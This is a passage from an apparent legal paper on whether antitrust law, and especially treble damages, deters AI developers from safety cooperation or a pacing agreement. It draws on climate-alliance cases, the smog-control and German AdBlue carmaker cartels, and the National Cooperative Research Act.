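The states would probably have struggled to win treble damages for their residents. The customers with the most to lose from net-zero insurance were coal and oil companies, which would have had to sue for themselves. Households that paid more for energy as a result would have been several steps removed from the insurance. The states could more credibly threaten document demands, penalties under their own laws and an order to stop. They also license and regulate insurance companies, so an insurer with American customers has reasons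 besides antitrust to stay on good terms with state officials.

Many alliance members were European, but that gave them little protection. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court let nineteen states, along with private plaintiffs, pursue claims that London reinsurers had joined American insurers in a plan to restrict the cover available in the United States. It did so even though British law permitted what the reinsurers had done in London.

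European authorities were meanwhile becoming more welcoming to such agreements. On 1 June 2023 the European Commission adopted guidelines with a new chapter on sustainability agreements. The Commission was unlikely to object to a shared environmental standard if it was voluntary and open to all competitors, members could go further than it required, and they exchanged no more sensitive information than they needed. The standard also could not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the members' combined share of each market was 20 percent or less. Other agreements could qualify for an exemption if the customers they affected got a fair share of the benefits. In February 2023 the British competition authority had proposed going further, by letting companies count a climate agreement's benefits to all British consumers.

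This guidance did not give the insurers immunity. They had 15 percent of world premiums but a larger share of reinsurance, because Munich Re, Swiss Re, Hannover Re and SCOR were all members. Refusing to insure a coal mine is also closer to a boycott than to a quality standard. Still, the Commission had published a draft of it a year before Munich Re left. A company concerned mainly about European law, under which plaintiffs recover only their actual loss, should therefore have been growing less worried that spring.

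### Texas v. BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest fund managers, in federal court in Tyler, Texas. Two more states joined in January 2025. The three firms invest mostly through funds that own a little of every large company, which makes them leading shareholders in companies that compete with one another. They owned shares in nine American coal producers, and their combined stake in seven of them was between 25 and 34 percent.

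The states alleged that the three managers had agreed to use those shares to make the coal companies produce less. BlackRock and State Street joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020, and all three managers joined a similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, in 2021, BlackRock and Vanguard on the same day. According to the states, the managers then pressed the coal companies to cut emissions, which the companies could realistically do only by mining less coal, and BlackRock and State Street voted against directors who disclosed too little about climate risk. Between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal rose by 25.5 percent while these producers cut their output by 19.2 percent. Privately held producers in the South Powder River Basin, a large coal region, increased their output by 6.1 percent.

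The states asked for damages, an injunction, civil penalties and restitution. They brought claims under the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act's ban on buying or using shares to lessen competition, the antitrust laws of nine states and the consumer protection laws of five. Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit* reported that the managers called these legal theories "half-baked and untested". The managers said the states had not described a single occasion when a manager told a coal company to produce less.

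On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let nearly all of the case go ahead (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). He had to assume that the states' allegations were true. The Clayton Act claim did not require an agreement among the managers, and he found it plausible that they had used their shares to reduce coal output. The Sherman Act claims did require an agreement, and he decided that joining the climate groups was not direct evidence of one, because each manager had made its commitment to the public and not necessarily to the others. Although he called it "a close call", he found enough evidence of an agreement in the states' allegations that the managers had behaved similarly, together with reasons to think they had not acted independently.

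One of those reasons was the managers' shared moral motive. They believed that climate change had to be fought, and they were more likely to succeed together. Kernodle said that good intentions do not excuse an antitrust violation, citing Supreme Court decisions on college sports and a bank merger, but he also treated them as evidence of a conspiracy. If AI developers have each warned the public about dangerous models, their warnings would be the same kind of evidence against them.

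The managers had also pressed coal companies to disclose the lifetime emissions of the coal they expected to sell. In a separate claim, the states argued that rivals could use those figures to work out one another's planned production. Kernodle found that claim plausible too. A pacing agreement would need similar disclosures, since developers could hardly check that the others had paused without knowing what those developers planned to train and when.

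The managers compared the climate groups to a trade association that sets standards, and cited a decision in favour of one whose members could ignore its recommendations. Kernodle distinguished that case because the climate groups had asked their members for commitments. But he refused to apply the per se rule. He wrote that coal producers who agreed to cut output would violate the rule, but that an agreement among investors to press producers in another industry was new to the courts. A pause agreed by AI developers would be more like the agreement among coal producers.

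He left for later the managers' best factual argument, which was that coal output rose if the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had cut it sharply. They also argued that coal had been declining for decades anyway.

The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states in a joint statement of interest and at the hearing. They argued that shareholders can violate the Clayton Act without controlling a company, and that large fund managers get no special treatment. They accepted that a fund manager may talk to directors about how a company is run. The federal government had been silent on climate alliances until the administration changed, when it began to support lawsuits over them. A year later, the Justice Department sided with the oil companies against Michigan.

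### Vanguard's settlement and the claims that remain

Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026 for $29.5 million. It also promised not to use its shares to direct companies' strategies, not to threaten to sell them in order to influence a company, and not to nominate directors, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It agreed to provide documents and witnesses for the case against BlackRock and State Street, but did not admit wrongdoing.

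According to people familiar with the matter, quoted in a news report that Instapundit's *DON’T MESS WITH TEXAS* reproduced, Vanguard wanted to avoid a distraction and tens of millions of dollars in legal fees. If so, settling cost it about as much as continuing to litigate, and would have been attractive even if the states could recover only single damages. The other terms may have required little change, since Vanguard described them as reaffirming what it already did. But companies have an interest in attributing settlements to legal bills, and settling also removed any risk that Vanguard would have to pay the damages for all three defendants.

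BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case, although they had lost an ally and now faced a hostile witness. In March 2026 they relied on *Illinois Brick* to ask Kernodle to throw out part of the damages claim. Consumers had bought electricity, which power companies generated partly from coal, and the managers argued that the chain from their shares to a household's bill ran through "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states replied that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect purchasers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026).

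Kernodle trimmed the suit but allowed Iowa's and Nebraska's claims on behalf of electricity consumers to proceed (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). Together, those two states have about 5 million residents, 1.5 percent of the American population. Texas, which led the suit and has about six times as many people, is not seeking damages for its electricity customers. The managers still face demands for an injunction and penalties, but the consumer damages at stake are much smaller than they would be if every state in the suit were seeking them.

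### Why the members left

Neither the insurers' departures nor the case against BlackRock and State Street gives much support to the idea that the threat of treble damages frightened the companies. The timing of the insurers' departures at first seems to fit that explanation, because they left without waiting for a lawsuit, when federal officials had said nothing and European officials were becoming more lenient. But the states had little prospect of winning treble damages from the insurers, and BlackRock and State Street, which had the most reason to fear a large joint judgment, are the ones that have refused to settle. Document demands, legal fees and years of attention from hostile officials are more likely causes of the departures, as they were for GARM.

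The substantive explanation is stronger here than it was for GARM. Insurers compete to sell insurance, so an agreement about whom to insure is closer to a classic restraint of trade than anything the fund managers did, and Judge Kernodle found even the managers' conduct a plausible violation. Munich Re left before the attorneys general wrote, two months after the protocol set targets for what had been a distant promise, and its stated reason was about what insurers could do together without undue legal risk. Its lawyers may simply have read the protocol and judged it too risky. Kernodle's ruling, however, came two years after Munich Re left. Victor Flatt, an environmental law professor, observed in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Victor Flatt examines BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street coal antitrust case* (2025) that the ruling proved no wrongdoing, though he thought it a reason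 for caution in joint efforts to cut emissions.

Some insurers may also have wanted to leave anyway. The July deadline meant that members would soon have to publish numbers and perhaps turn away business, and antitrust advice gave them a respectable reason to leave. Munich Re and Swiss Re both said they would keep their own climate goals, which counts against this explanation, but a company can drop a private goal more quietly than a shared one. Later events make this explanation more plausible. After Donald Trump's election in 2024, financial companies left climate groups in large numbers, including all the major American and Canadian banks in a sister alliance, and Munich Re left several more groups, according to ESG Today's *Munich Re Exits Major Net Zero Coalitions*. These departures happened without any change to the Sherman Act, although the officials enforcing it had changed.

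Aviva and Generali, two founders with little business in the United States, stayed after most of the other insurers had left. If members had mainly wanted to escape the targets, those two would have had the same reason to leave. This suggests that American law and politics were the main pressure, though two companies are a small sample and both may have cared more about the climate. AI developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could not reduce their exposure by doing little business in the United States, because they are American companies with customers in every state.

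Politics and antitrust law are harder to separate in the United States. Texas blacklisted BlackRock over its climate policies before suing it. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was back in favour with the state's Republican leaders while it invested in data centres and the gas plants that power them. The attorney general's lawsuit against it was still pending.

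## Agreements to slow a technology: smog controls and diesel exhaust cleaning

Texas accused the fund managers of holding back other companies' coal, whereas carmakers have twice been accused of agreeing to hold back their own technology, first in the United States over smog-control devices and decades later in Europe over diesel exhaust cleaning. These cases are the closest precedents for a pacing agreement. Public authorities acted against the carmakers both times. In American courts, the states, cities, farmers, drivers and dealers who sued them for damages all lost.

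### The smog-control case

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that they had worked together since 1953 to delay anti-pollution devices. According to Time's *Autos*, the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on such devices. This encouragement did not protect them once the department decided that they had used the joint work to delay the devices.

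The carmakers had allegedly agreed not to compete in researching, making, installing or patenting pollution controls, or in buying patents from outsiders. The Ninth Circuit's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a ruling on later private suits, lists three motives that the plaintiffs suggested. The devices would make cars more expensive without making them more attractive to buyers. The first company to perfect a device might win exclusive contracts with government buyers. And if any company showed that a device worked, legislators might require it on every car. If the plaintiffs were right, the carmakers would have needed an agreement because each could gain from being first, even though all of them stood to lose if any company succeeded.

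The government's case ended that October without a trial, in a consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces). The companies promised to stop cooperating in this way, but they did not admit breaking the law and paid no fine. The decree banned them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators on emission and safety standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). New York City challenged the decree, but the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed it in March 1970.

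The form of the settlement made damages harder to win. Under section 5 of the Clayton Act, private plaintiffs can use a judgment the government has won as initial evidence of a violation, but they can't use a consent decree entered before any witness has testified. The states and cities that sued the carmakers would therefore have had to prove the conspiracy themselves.

The decree also restricted the industry for longer than the government wanted. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed with the companies not to renew it. The court withdrew its approval because the two sides had not followed the statutory procedure for changing antitrust settlements, and in November 1982 it entered a Modified Final Judgment at their request. Carmakers therefore faced limits on sharing pollution technology for more than a decade, and those limits probably covered some useful sharing.

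### Suits by states, cities and farmers

Some of the private plaintiffs claimed to represent every person in the country, and others every farmer, according to *In re Multidistrict Private Civil Treble Damage Antitrust Litigation*, a scholarly note on the early suits. Fifteen states tried to go directly to the Supreme Court with the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), but in 1972 the Court declined to hear them.

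Governments said smog had damaged their property and cost them money, and farmers said it had reduced their crops. The trial judge let the claims proceed because the plaintiffs might be able to prove them. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 1973, holding that section 4 of the Clayton Act did not cover these losses even if a conspiracy had caused them.

Section 4 compensates people injured in their "business or property", which the court took to mean commercial enterprises. The states and cities had not claimed a loss to any business. A farm is a business, but section 4 also requires an injury "by reason of" the violation. The court read this as requiring an injury in the part of the economy where competition had disappeared, here the development and sale of pollution controls. Farmers did no business there, so they were "not even on the firing range". The Ninth Circuit rejected in the same way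 a claim by ten Chicago aldermen on behalf of the city's residents.

The carmakers conceded that inventors and manufacturers of pollution-control devices were in the affected market. A company that had failed to sell the carmakers a device could therefore try to claim treble damages, but people who breathed the smog could not.

The court gave the severity of the penalty as one reason for being strict. It let the same plaintiffs continue seeking an injunction because that part of the statute did not expose defendants to "punitive and potentially disastrous judgments for treble damages". The ruling is a clear example of the pattern Stephen Calkins described, in which judges compensate for heavy damages.

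The request for an injunction failed as well. The decree had already stopped the alleged conduct, so the plaintiffs asked the court to make the carmakers fit controls to cars already on the road and repay owners who had paid for the fitting themselves. The appeals court refused both requests in 1976 and ended the claims of 22 states, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). It refused repayment because the statute covers only threatened losses, not past ones. It refused the refitting because the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", so cleaning the air would not have restored competition. The plaintiffs still had no finding on whether the carmakers had conspired.

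Some plaintiffs would do better today. Later in 1976, Congress allowed states to sue for consumers' losses, and in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a consumer who pays too much has suffered an injury to property. Subscribers to an AI model could therefore claim damages if a pause had cost them money. People who buy nothing in the market but are affected by what companies do there would still have great difficulty claiming damages.

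### The German carmakers' meetings

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings. One subject was a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Injecting more AdBlue removes more of these gases, but drivers have to refill more often unless the manufacturer finds room for a larger tank.

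From June 2009 to October 2014 the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department. The Commission objected that each company no longer had to wonder whether a rival would clean its exhaust better than the law required, according to EUbusiness. The companies had the technology to exceed the legal requirement, according to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. The Commission did not accuse them of agreeing to cheat emissions tests.

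The EU treaty expressly forbids competitors to limit technical development. The Commission found an infringement "by object", so it did not have to prove any effect on the market. The "by object" category is the nearest European equivalent of the per se rule, although the exemption for agreements that benefit customers remains available in principle.

The companies said they had organised the meetings to avoid competition law problems, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. The Commission replied that the companies advertised their cars' environmental performance and that their own documents described refilling as important to customers. Companies can thus compete on a technical subject, and organising a meeting carefully does not help if they are wrong about what they may legally agree on there.

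Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of roughly €727 million by reporting the cartel. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) notes that the Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because the case was new. Without that reduction, which American treble damages do not allow, Volkswagen and BMW would together have owed about €1.09 billion.

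The Commission's initial charges, issued in April 2019, were broader and covered AdBlue systems from 2006 as well as particle filters for petrol cars, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. BMW set aside about €1.4 billion that month. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* reports that the company released around €1 billion of this in May 2021, after the Commission had dropped most of the charges. Legal uncertainty therefore tied up this money for two years, even in a system that does not treble damages.

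### What the carmakers could do together

The Commission's competition department also identified eight kinds of cooperation on the same exhaust systems that it saw no reason to pursue.

| Cooperation | Main reason for leaving it alone |
|---|---|
| Shared software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each company set up the software for its own models |
| Concentrating joint work on liquid systems | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies |
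| Standard filler neck | Any bottle or pump would fit, with no apparent loss of cleaning |
| Joint specifications for parts | They were minimum requirements, which any company could exceed |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could make one product suitable for all the cars |
| Warnings to refill | Customers did not appear to choose cars on this basis |
| Planning a refill network | The cars needed one, and companies shared only anonymised, combined data |
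| Common position on future laws | It was confined to influencing legislation |

The European Commission letter is not a formal decision, but it is a useful guide. The companies could agree on a minimum that each was free to exceed. Their agreement on tank sizes was closer to a maximum, because it discouraged them from offering cleaner exhaust that required a bigger tank.

An agreement among AI developers on a minimum test for dangerous capabilities would resemble the carmakers' joint specifications, since any developer could still test more thoroughly. A pacing agreement, by contrast, limits how far or how fast its members may go, and they could not use anonymised data like the carmakers' figures for the refill network to verify compliance.

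The department was more lenient about lobbying than the American decree of 1969, which had banned joint positions before regulators. That decree was stricter than American law generally is, since the Supreme Court had held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to lobby together for legislation. AI developers in the United States and Europe can therefore jointly ask for a law requiring a pause, so long as they don't use the discussions to agree on one among themselves.

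### The American suits over German cars

American drivers (indirect purchasers) and car dealers (direct purchasers) began suing the German companies in 2017, relying on reports of the European investigations. They first alleged an agreement to slow innovation across the whole car, but their only specific examples were AdBlue tanks and a rule that convertible roofs should open and close only below 31 miles per hour.

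Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed these complaints in June 2019 because allegations about two minor features could not support a theory about whole cars. He dismissed the amended versions in March 2020, although he accepted this time that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an agreement on AdBlue, including who had agreed, where and when.

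The drivers argued that agreeing to reduce quality is equivalent to agreeing to reduce output, and so is unlawful per se. Breyer had earlier accepted the logic of that argument, but he didn't accept that this agreement necessarily reduced quality. The drivers themselves said that injecting less AdBlue reduced engine clogging, and the dealers said that smaller tanks left room for other features, though these benefits came with more pollution. Breyer applied the rule of reason because companies that set a common technical standard may help their customers.

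The plaintiffs then had to identify a market in which the agreement could have harmed competition. The drivers suggested a market for German diesel cars, but also alleged that competition from Japanese hybrids had driven the companies to collude. The dealers proposed German luxury cars, which left out Lexus and Tesla. Their alternative, all luxury cars, was more plausible, but they put the defendants' share of that market at about half, and courts generally want about 65 percent before they presume market power. Breyer also held that a European finding about European law could not establish a Sherman Act violation.

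In their wider theory, which they called "no arms race", the dealers alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete for market share through new technology. They included the companies' failure to invest in electric cars, but their own complaint contained an innocent explanation for it, since the companies had already spent heavily on diesel.

Breyer dismissed the case for the third and last time in October 2020. The drivers had now proposed a market for diesel passenger cars, but he thought these obviously compete with cars using other fuels, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Time's Not A Charm* (2020). The dealers appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in October 2021. The Commission had issued its decision by then, but the appeals court saw no explanation of how breaches of European law involving cars sold in Europe made the American claims plausible. It refused a rehearing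 in January 2022, according to Moreno's *9th Circ. Won't Rehear Dealers' German Car Antitrust MDL* (2022).

### Pricing slower innovation

These plaintiffs failed before any court asked how much they had lost. Had they got that far, they would have had to prove the value of something that did not exist. When companies slow a technology, each buyer's loss is

(V₁ − P₁) − (V₀ − P₀)

where V₁ and P₁ are the value and price of the product that competition would have produced, and V₀ and P₀ are those of the product actually on sale. The buyer also has to show when the better product would have arrived.

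Suppose a smog device would have added $100 to the price of a car and prevented $300 in harm to the public, including $20 to the driver. By keeping the device off the car, the conspiracy saved the driver $100 and caused the driver $20 in harm, a net gain of $80. Everyone else lost $280, but the 1973 ruling would bar most of them from claiming damages.

Customers of AI developers could make a better case because they want more capable models for themselves. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model worth $24 to him, and a pause delays a better one worth $32. If the developer would have kept the price at $20, he loses $8 a month. Ten million such subscribers would lose $480 million over a six-month pause, or $1.44 billion after trebling. But if the better model would have cost $30, the pause leaves each of them $2 a month better off. A class action would probably include people in both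 situations, and the defendants would use that to oppose certification. The consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic* have to address this problem in their theory of damages.

Once plaintiffs have proved that they lost something, American courts let them estimate the amount, because the defendants' wrongdoing has made precision impossible. The estimate would be easiest if AI developers had held back a finished model, because their own tests would show how well it performed. If they had stopped research, nobody would know what they might have discovered, but an economist could still look at progress before the pause or at developers that had not joined it. AI companies publish prices and test results often enough to make such comparisons possible.

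### Damages in Europe

The EU's 2014 Damages Directive entitles victims to full compensation, including lost profits and interest, but forbids national courts to award more. Infringers are jointly and severally liable, as in the United States, but under the Directive a settlement reduces the victim's remaining claim by the settling company's share of the harm, and a company that pays more than its share can recover contributions from the others based on their responsibility for the harm.

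Under the Directive, the last of the four equal firms in the earlier example would owe $125 million plus interest, not $1,350 million.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Three times the loss, with little or no interest | The loss, with interest |
| Contribution | None | Yes |
| Effect of a settlement on the others | Subtracts the amount paid | Subtracts the settling company's share of the harm |
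| Use of a public authority's case | A consent decree before testimony proves nothing | A Commission decision proves the infringement |
| Public penalty in the carmakers' case | None | €875 million |

European plaintiffs also get more help with proof. National courts cannot contradict the Commission's finding of an infringement, and under the Directive, courts presume that cartels cause harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. Buyers still have to estimate how much they lost, with the same doubts about what companies would have sold and at what price. The presumption of harm would not apply to the German carmakers, whose conduct ended weeks before the EU adopted the Directive, but victims already had a right to compensation under European law.

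A company that reports a cartel is also partly protected, because it normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers. It owes other victims only if they cannot get full compensation from the other infringers. Europe relies mainly on fines to punish and on damages to compensate, while American treble damages partly punish and partly compensate.

### From cars to a pause in AI development

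Public authorities got further than private plaintiffs because they did not have to show that any particular person had lost money. The Justice Department obtained its decree and the Commission its fines by challenging the agreements themselves. Ending treble damages would not have changed either result, since American plaintiffs recovered no damages, which supports the substantive explanation. A developer whose lawyers had studied only the carmakers' cases would worry more about regulators than about class actions.

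Those lawyers should hesitate before relying on the plaintiffs' failures, though. Breyer dismissed the German case partly because the companies faced so many competitors. A pause covering only half of the leading AI developers would do little to slow the technology, but if it covered nearly all of them, plaintiffs could show the market power that the car dealers could not. AI developers would also be limiting their main product, whereas Breyer described AdBlue tanks as a "niche" feature, so the plaintiffs would have a stronger argument for the per se rule.

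The German companies also had to pay for three rounds of motions and an appeal over more than four years, even though the dealers never obtained discovery. In the earlier example of five AI developers, suppose the plaintiffs had no chance of winning and the defendants refused to settle. Each developer would still face a 25 percent chance of a $30 million defence bill, or an expected cost of $7.5 million. That is well below its $20 million gain, so it would join the agreement if it trusted its lawyers' prediction. A smaller company with the same bill but a smaller gain might not join.

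The carmakers' agreements differ most from a pacing agreement in their purpose. The carmakers allegedly delayed or limited cleaner exhaust, which protects people's health, whereas developers who paused would claim to be protecting the public from their own products. That might make regulators less eager to act and might help the developers qualify for the European exemption, but in an American court they would still have to overcome *Professional Engineers*. Plaintiffs would also argue that the pause had itself harmed the public, because a delay in AI could delay medical research or better defences against cyberattacks.

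## Joint research with single damages: the 1984 Act and its successors

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, fifteen years after the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research to delay smog controls. Under the Act, competitors who told the government about a research venture would owe only actual damages, rather than treble damages, if a court later found that the venture violated antitrust law. Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. If fear of treble damages had been keeping companies from cooperating lawfully, the Act should have led more of them to cooperate.

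### What Congress heard about treble damages

Many members of Congress worried about Japan, whose government organised joint research among its companies and helped pay for it. Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, recounts that congressional committees considered ten bills on joint research in eighteen months. The House passed its version by 417 votes to none, and the Senate by 97 to none. Supporters argued that American companies were falling behind partly because fear of treble damages kept them from pooling their research.

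D. Bruce Merrifield, an assistant secretary of commerce, put this most strongly, testifying that no large company's lawyers would let its chief executive approve a joint research project that carried a risk of treble damages and criminal penalties. Even his testimony mixes the remedies explanation with the substantive one, because prosecutors generally bring criminal charges only for per se offences. A lawyer who feared such charges must have doubted that joint research was lawful, and a limit on damages would not have removed that doubt.

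The evidence for such claims was thin. Justice Department officials said that legal uncertainty was holding back joint research, but they could not name a venture it had prevented. A lawyer for the National Science Foundation identified only 21 new research-only ventures formed between 1977 and 1979, but companies may not have wanted more. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, thought that the difficulty of managing joint ventures, rather than antitrust law, put executives off. Another professor, Lawrence Sullivan, told the Senate there was no evidence that antitrust concerns had deterred useful research ventures. According to Wright, Congress essentially ignored these objections.

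The most specific example was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), whose twenty or so owners included Boeing, Kodak and National Semiconductor. In January 1983 a prominent plaintiffs' law firm threatened to sue each owner. MCC's founders said that fear of antitrust liability had made many companies hesitate to join, but the owners went ahead and invested $600 million. The founders had a reason to stress the danger, because they were lobbying for the Act and MCC's president spoke at almost every hearing.

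Control Data, one of the owners, estimated that its $14 million investment would give it access within three years to research costing about $119 million. A company with that much to gain can accept considerable legal risk.

### How the Act works

The current text, the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, applies when two or more companies work together on research, experiments, prototypes, testing or production, or exchange research information.

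Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, any member can file a notice with the Attorney General and the FTC that identifies the members and the venture's purpose. The agencies then have 30 days to publish a short description in the Federal Register. Protection starts on publication, or at the end of the 30 days if the agencies publish nothing. The agencies do not approve the venture and can still sue it. To keep its protection, the venture must file again within 90 days of any change in membership.

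Anyone who later sues over conduct described in the notice can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal fees. This limit applies to private plaintiffs, *parens patriae* suits and damages under state antitrust laws, so a state cannot restore treble damages through its own statute. The Act does not mention the civil penalties that some states can seek, or the federal government's right to treble damages when it is itself a victim.

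Under the Act, interest normally runs from the earliest provable injury instead of from the complaint, so the plaintiff gets more interest than usual. If a venture did $100 million of harm five years before judgment and the rate was 4 percent, the members would owe about $120 million. Without the notice, they would owe at least $300 million.

The Act's other two protections don't require a notice. Courts must apply the rule of reason to companies that make or carry out a contract for a joint venture. A winning defendant can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Few suits that survive a motion to dismiss will meet that standard, so most winning defendants will still pay their own lawyers.

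The definition of a joint venture excludes some conduct, which gets none of these protections. Members lose them if they divide up markets, exchange information about prices, costs or marketing that the venture does not reasonably need, or restrict what a member makes or sells outside the venture. Limits on a member's separate research are also excluded, unless the venture needs them to protect confidential information. Such conduct isn't automatically illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to it, including treble damages.

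### Factories and standards bodies

The 1984 Act covered joint research but not the manufacture of the resulting products. According to *Encouraging Production Joint Ventures* (1992), a number of academics and business leaders thought the Act had not gone far enough. In 1993 Congress extended it to production ventures, but limited their damages only if their main facilities are in the United States. The companies that control the venture's members must also be American, or come from a country that treats American companies no worse than its own in joint production.

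In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop voluntary standards. According to a committee report on an earlier version of the bill, one aim was "eliminating the threat of treble damages" for standards work that these organisations disclosed (U.S. Congress, 2003). To qualify, an organisation must be open, balance the interests involved, decide by consensus and allow appeals. Congress deliberately excluded the companies that send engineers to the meetings from this extension.

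| Protection | Research or production venture | Standards organisation | Companies that take part in standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason | Yes, without notice | Yes, without notice | Not guaranteed |
| Actual damages only | After notice | After notice | No, if they are likely to benefit directly |
| Fees after defeating a frivolous claim | Yes, without notice | Yes, without notice | Yes, unless the court finds that the standards work broke the law |

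If a court finds that a standard violates antitrust law, the standards organisation owes single damages, while the large companies that wrote the standard can owe treble damages. The 2004 amendment would have protected a body like GARM from treble damages, if it had met the conditions and filed notice, but not members such as Mars or Unilever.

### What a venture can still owe

A venture that files a notice still faces class actions and discovery. Its members remain jointly and severally liable, with no right to contribution. In the earlier example of five AI developers, suppose that they had filed, that interest added $160 million to the $1 billion loss, and that the price of a settlement fell from $60 million to $20 million. A developer that lost at trial after the other four had settled would owe

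$1,000 million + $160 million + $50 million − $80 million = $1,130 million.

If the chances of being sued, settling and losing stayed the same, the developer's expected cost would fall from $48.6 million to about $23.6 million, which is still more than the $20 million it expected to gain. The Act alone would therefore not make joining worthwhile for this developer. If Congress also changed joint liability so that each developer owed only its own fifth of the damages and fees, the expected cost would fall to about $12.5 million, less than the expected gain.

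### Separating the damages from the legal test

The number of notices filed cannot by itself show whether the limit on damages worked. The limit is the only one of the three protections that requires a notice, so each filing suggests that the filers thought single damages worth having. It does not show that the venture would have failed to form without them. A notice costs little to prepare, and companies that had already decided to work together might file one as a precaution. Others might form a venture because of the new legal test and never file, perhaps to keep their plans from competitors.

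Comparing the number of joint ventures before and after 1984 does not solve the problem either, because Congress changed the damages and wrote the rule of reason into law on the same day. The economy was also recovering from a severe recession in 1984, and Wright notes that companies form more joint ventures in good times than in recessions. The unanimous votes showed executives that Congress approved of joint research, which could have encouraged them even without the change in damages.

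Wright observes that the Act's sponsors repeatedly called it a clarification of the law, which could be true only of the rule of reason, since the limit on damages was new. This might seem to separate the effects of the two changes. If courts would have applied the rule of reason to joint research anyway, the Act changed little except the remedy, and any ventures it caused would support the remedies explanation.

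Companies act on what they believe the law to be. Courts had decided few cases on joint research, so lawyers had little precedent to rely on. In 1993 Congress found that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit" useful cooperation (U.S. Congress). Correcting such a mistake could lead to new ventures that the law had never forbidden, even if damages stayed the same.

Lawsuits are no better as a test. If plaintiffs rarely sue registered ventures, there will be too few awards to show what difference single damages make. The rarity would also be hard to interpret, because lawyers may not think single damages are worth suing for, the rule of reason may make the cases too hard to win, or most joint research may harm nobody.

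The 1993 amendments allow a better comparison. The rule-of-reason clause covers production ventures wherever their factories are, but the limit on damages covers only those based mainly in the United States. Suppose companies formed 40 ventures a year with American factories and 40 with factories abroad before 1993, and the numbers then rose to 60 and 50. The clearer legal test and general economic conditions could explain the ten extra ventures abroad and ten of the twenty extra in the United States. The remaining ten would then be the estimated effect of single damages.

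Even this estimate would be rough. Companies choose where to build for many reasons, and the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in January 1994, added new ones. A researcher would also need records from outside the Federal Register, because a production venture with its factory abroad has little reason to file. Still, such a difference would be much better evidence than the total number of filings, since both groups got the same legal test and only one got single damages.

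### AI safety testing and informal exchanges

AI developers could use the Act now for some safety work. Felstead thinks it would probably cover developers who jointly design and run red-teaming tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, or who share benchmarks of model robustness. Both look like the experiments, testing and exchanges of research information that the Act lists.

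Two developers that signed an agreement to test each other's unreleased models for dangerous capabilities could file a notice within 90 days of signing, describing the work in general terms. Their liability for the work would then be limited to actual damages. If a third developer joined, they would have to file again. They would also need to keep release dates and prices out of the exchange unless the tests required them. That could be difficult, because testing an unreleased model reveals something about what its developer is about to sell.

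The procedure suits a planned project better than everyday contact between researchers. If a researcher finds a new way around a model's safeguards and calls a friend at a rival company, there is no written agreement from which to count the 90 days and no list of members to file. Felstead points out that the rule-of-reason clause also refers to a contract, although the Act defines a joint venture more broadly. The developers could sign and file a general agreement in advance, but it would protect only exchanges within its terms, which researchers would have to know. However, a single warning about a dangerous flaw is unlikely to harm competition, so it carries little antitrust risk even without the Act.

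Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, wants the government to build on the Act. In April 2026 he urged the FTC and the Justice Department to announce that they would not ordinarily challenge joint research or standards for AI safety (Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*). He argued that uncertainty leads companies to give up projects that may not be profitable for them, even when the public would benefit greatly. His argument is plausible, but he named no project that companies had given up, and neither did the officials who testified before the 1984 Act was passed.

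### Why a pacing agreement probably falls outside

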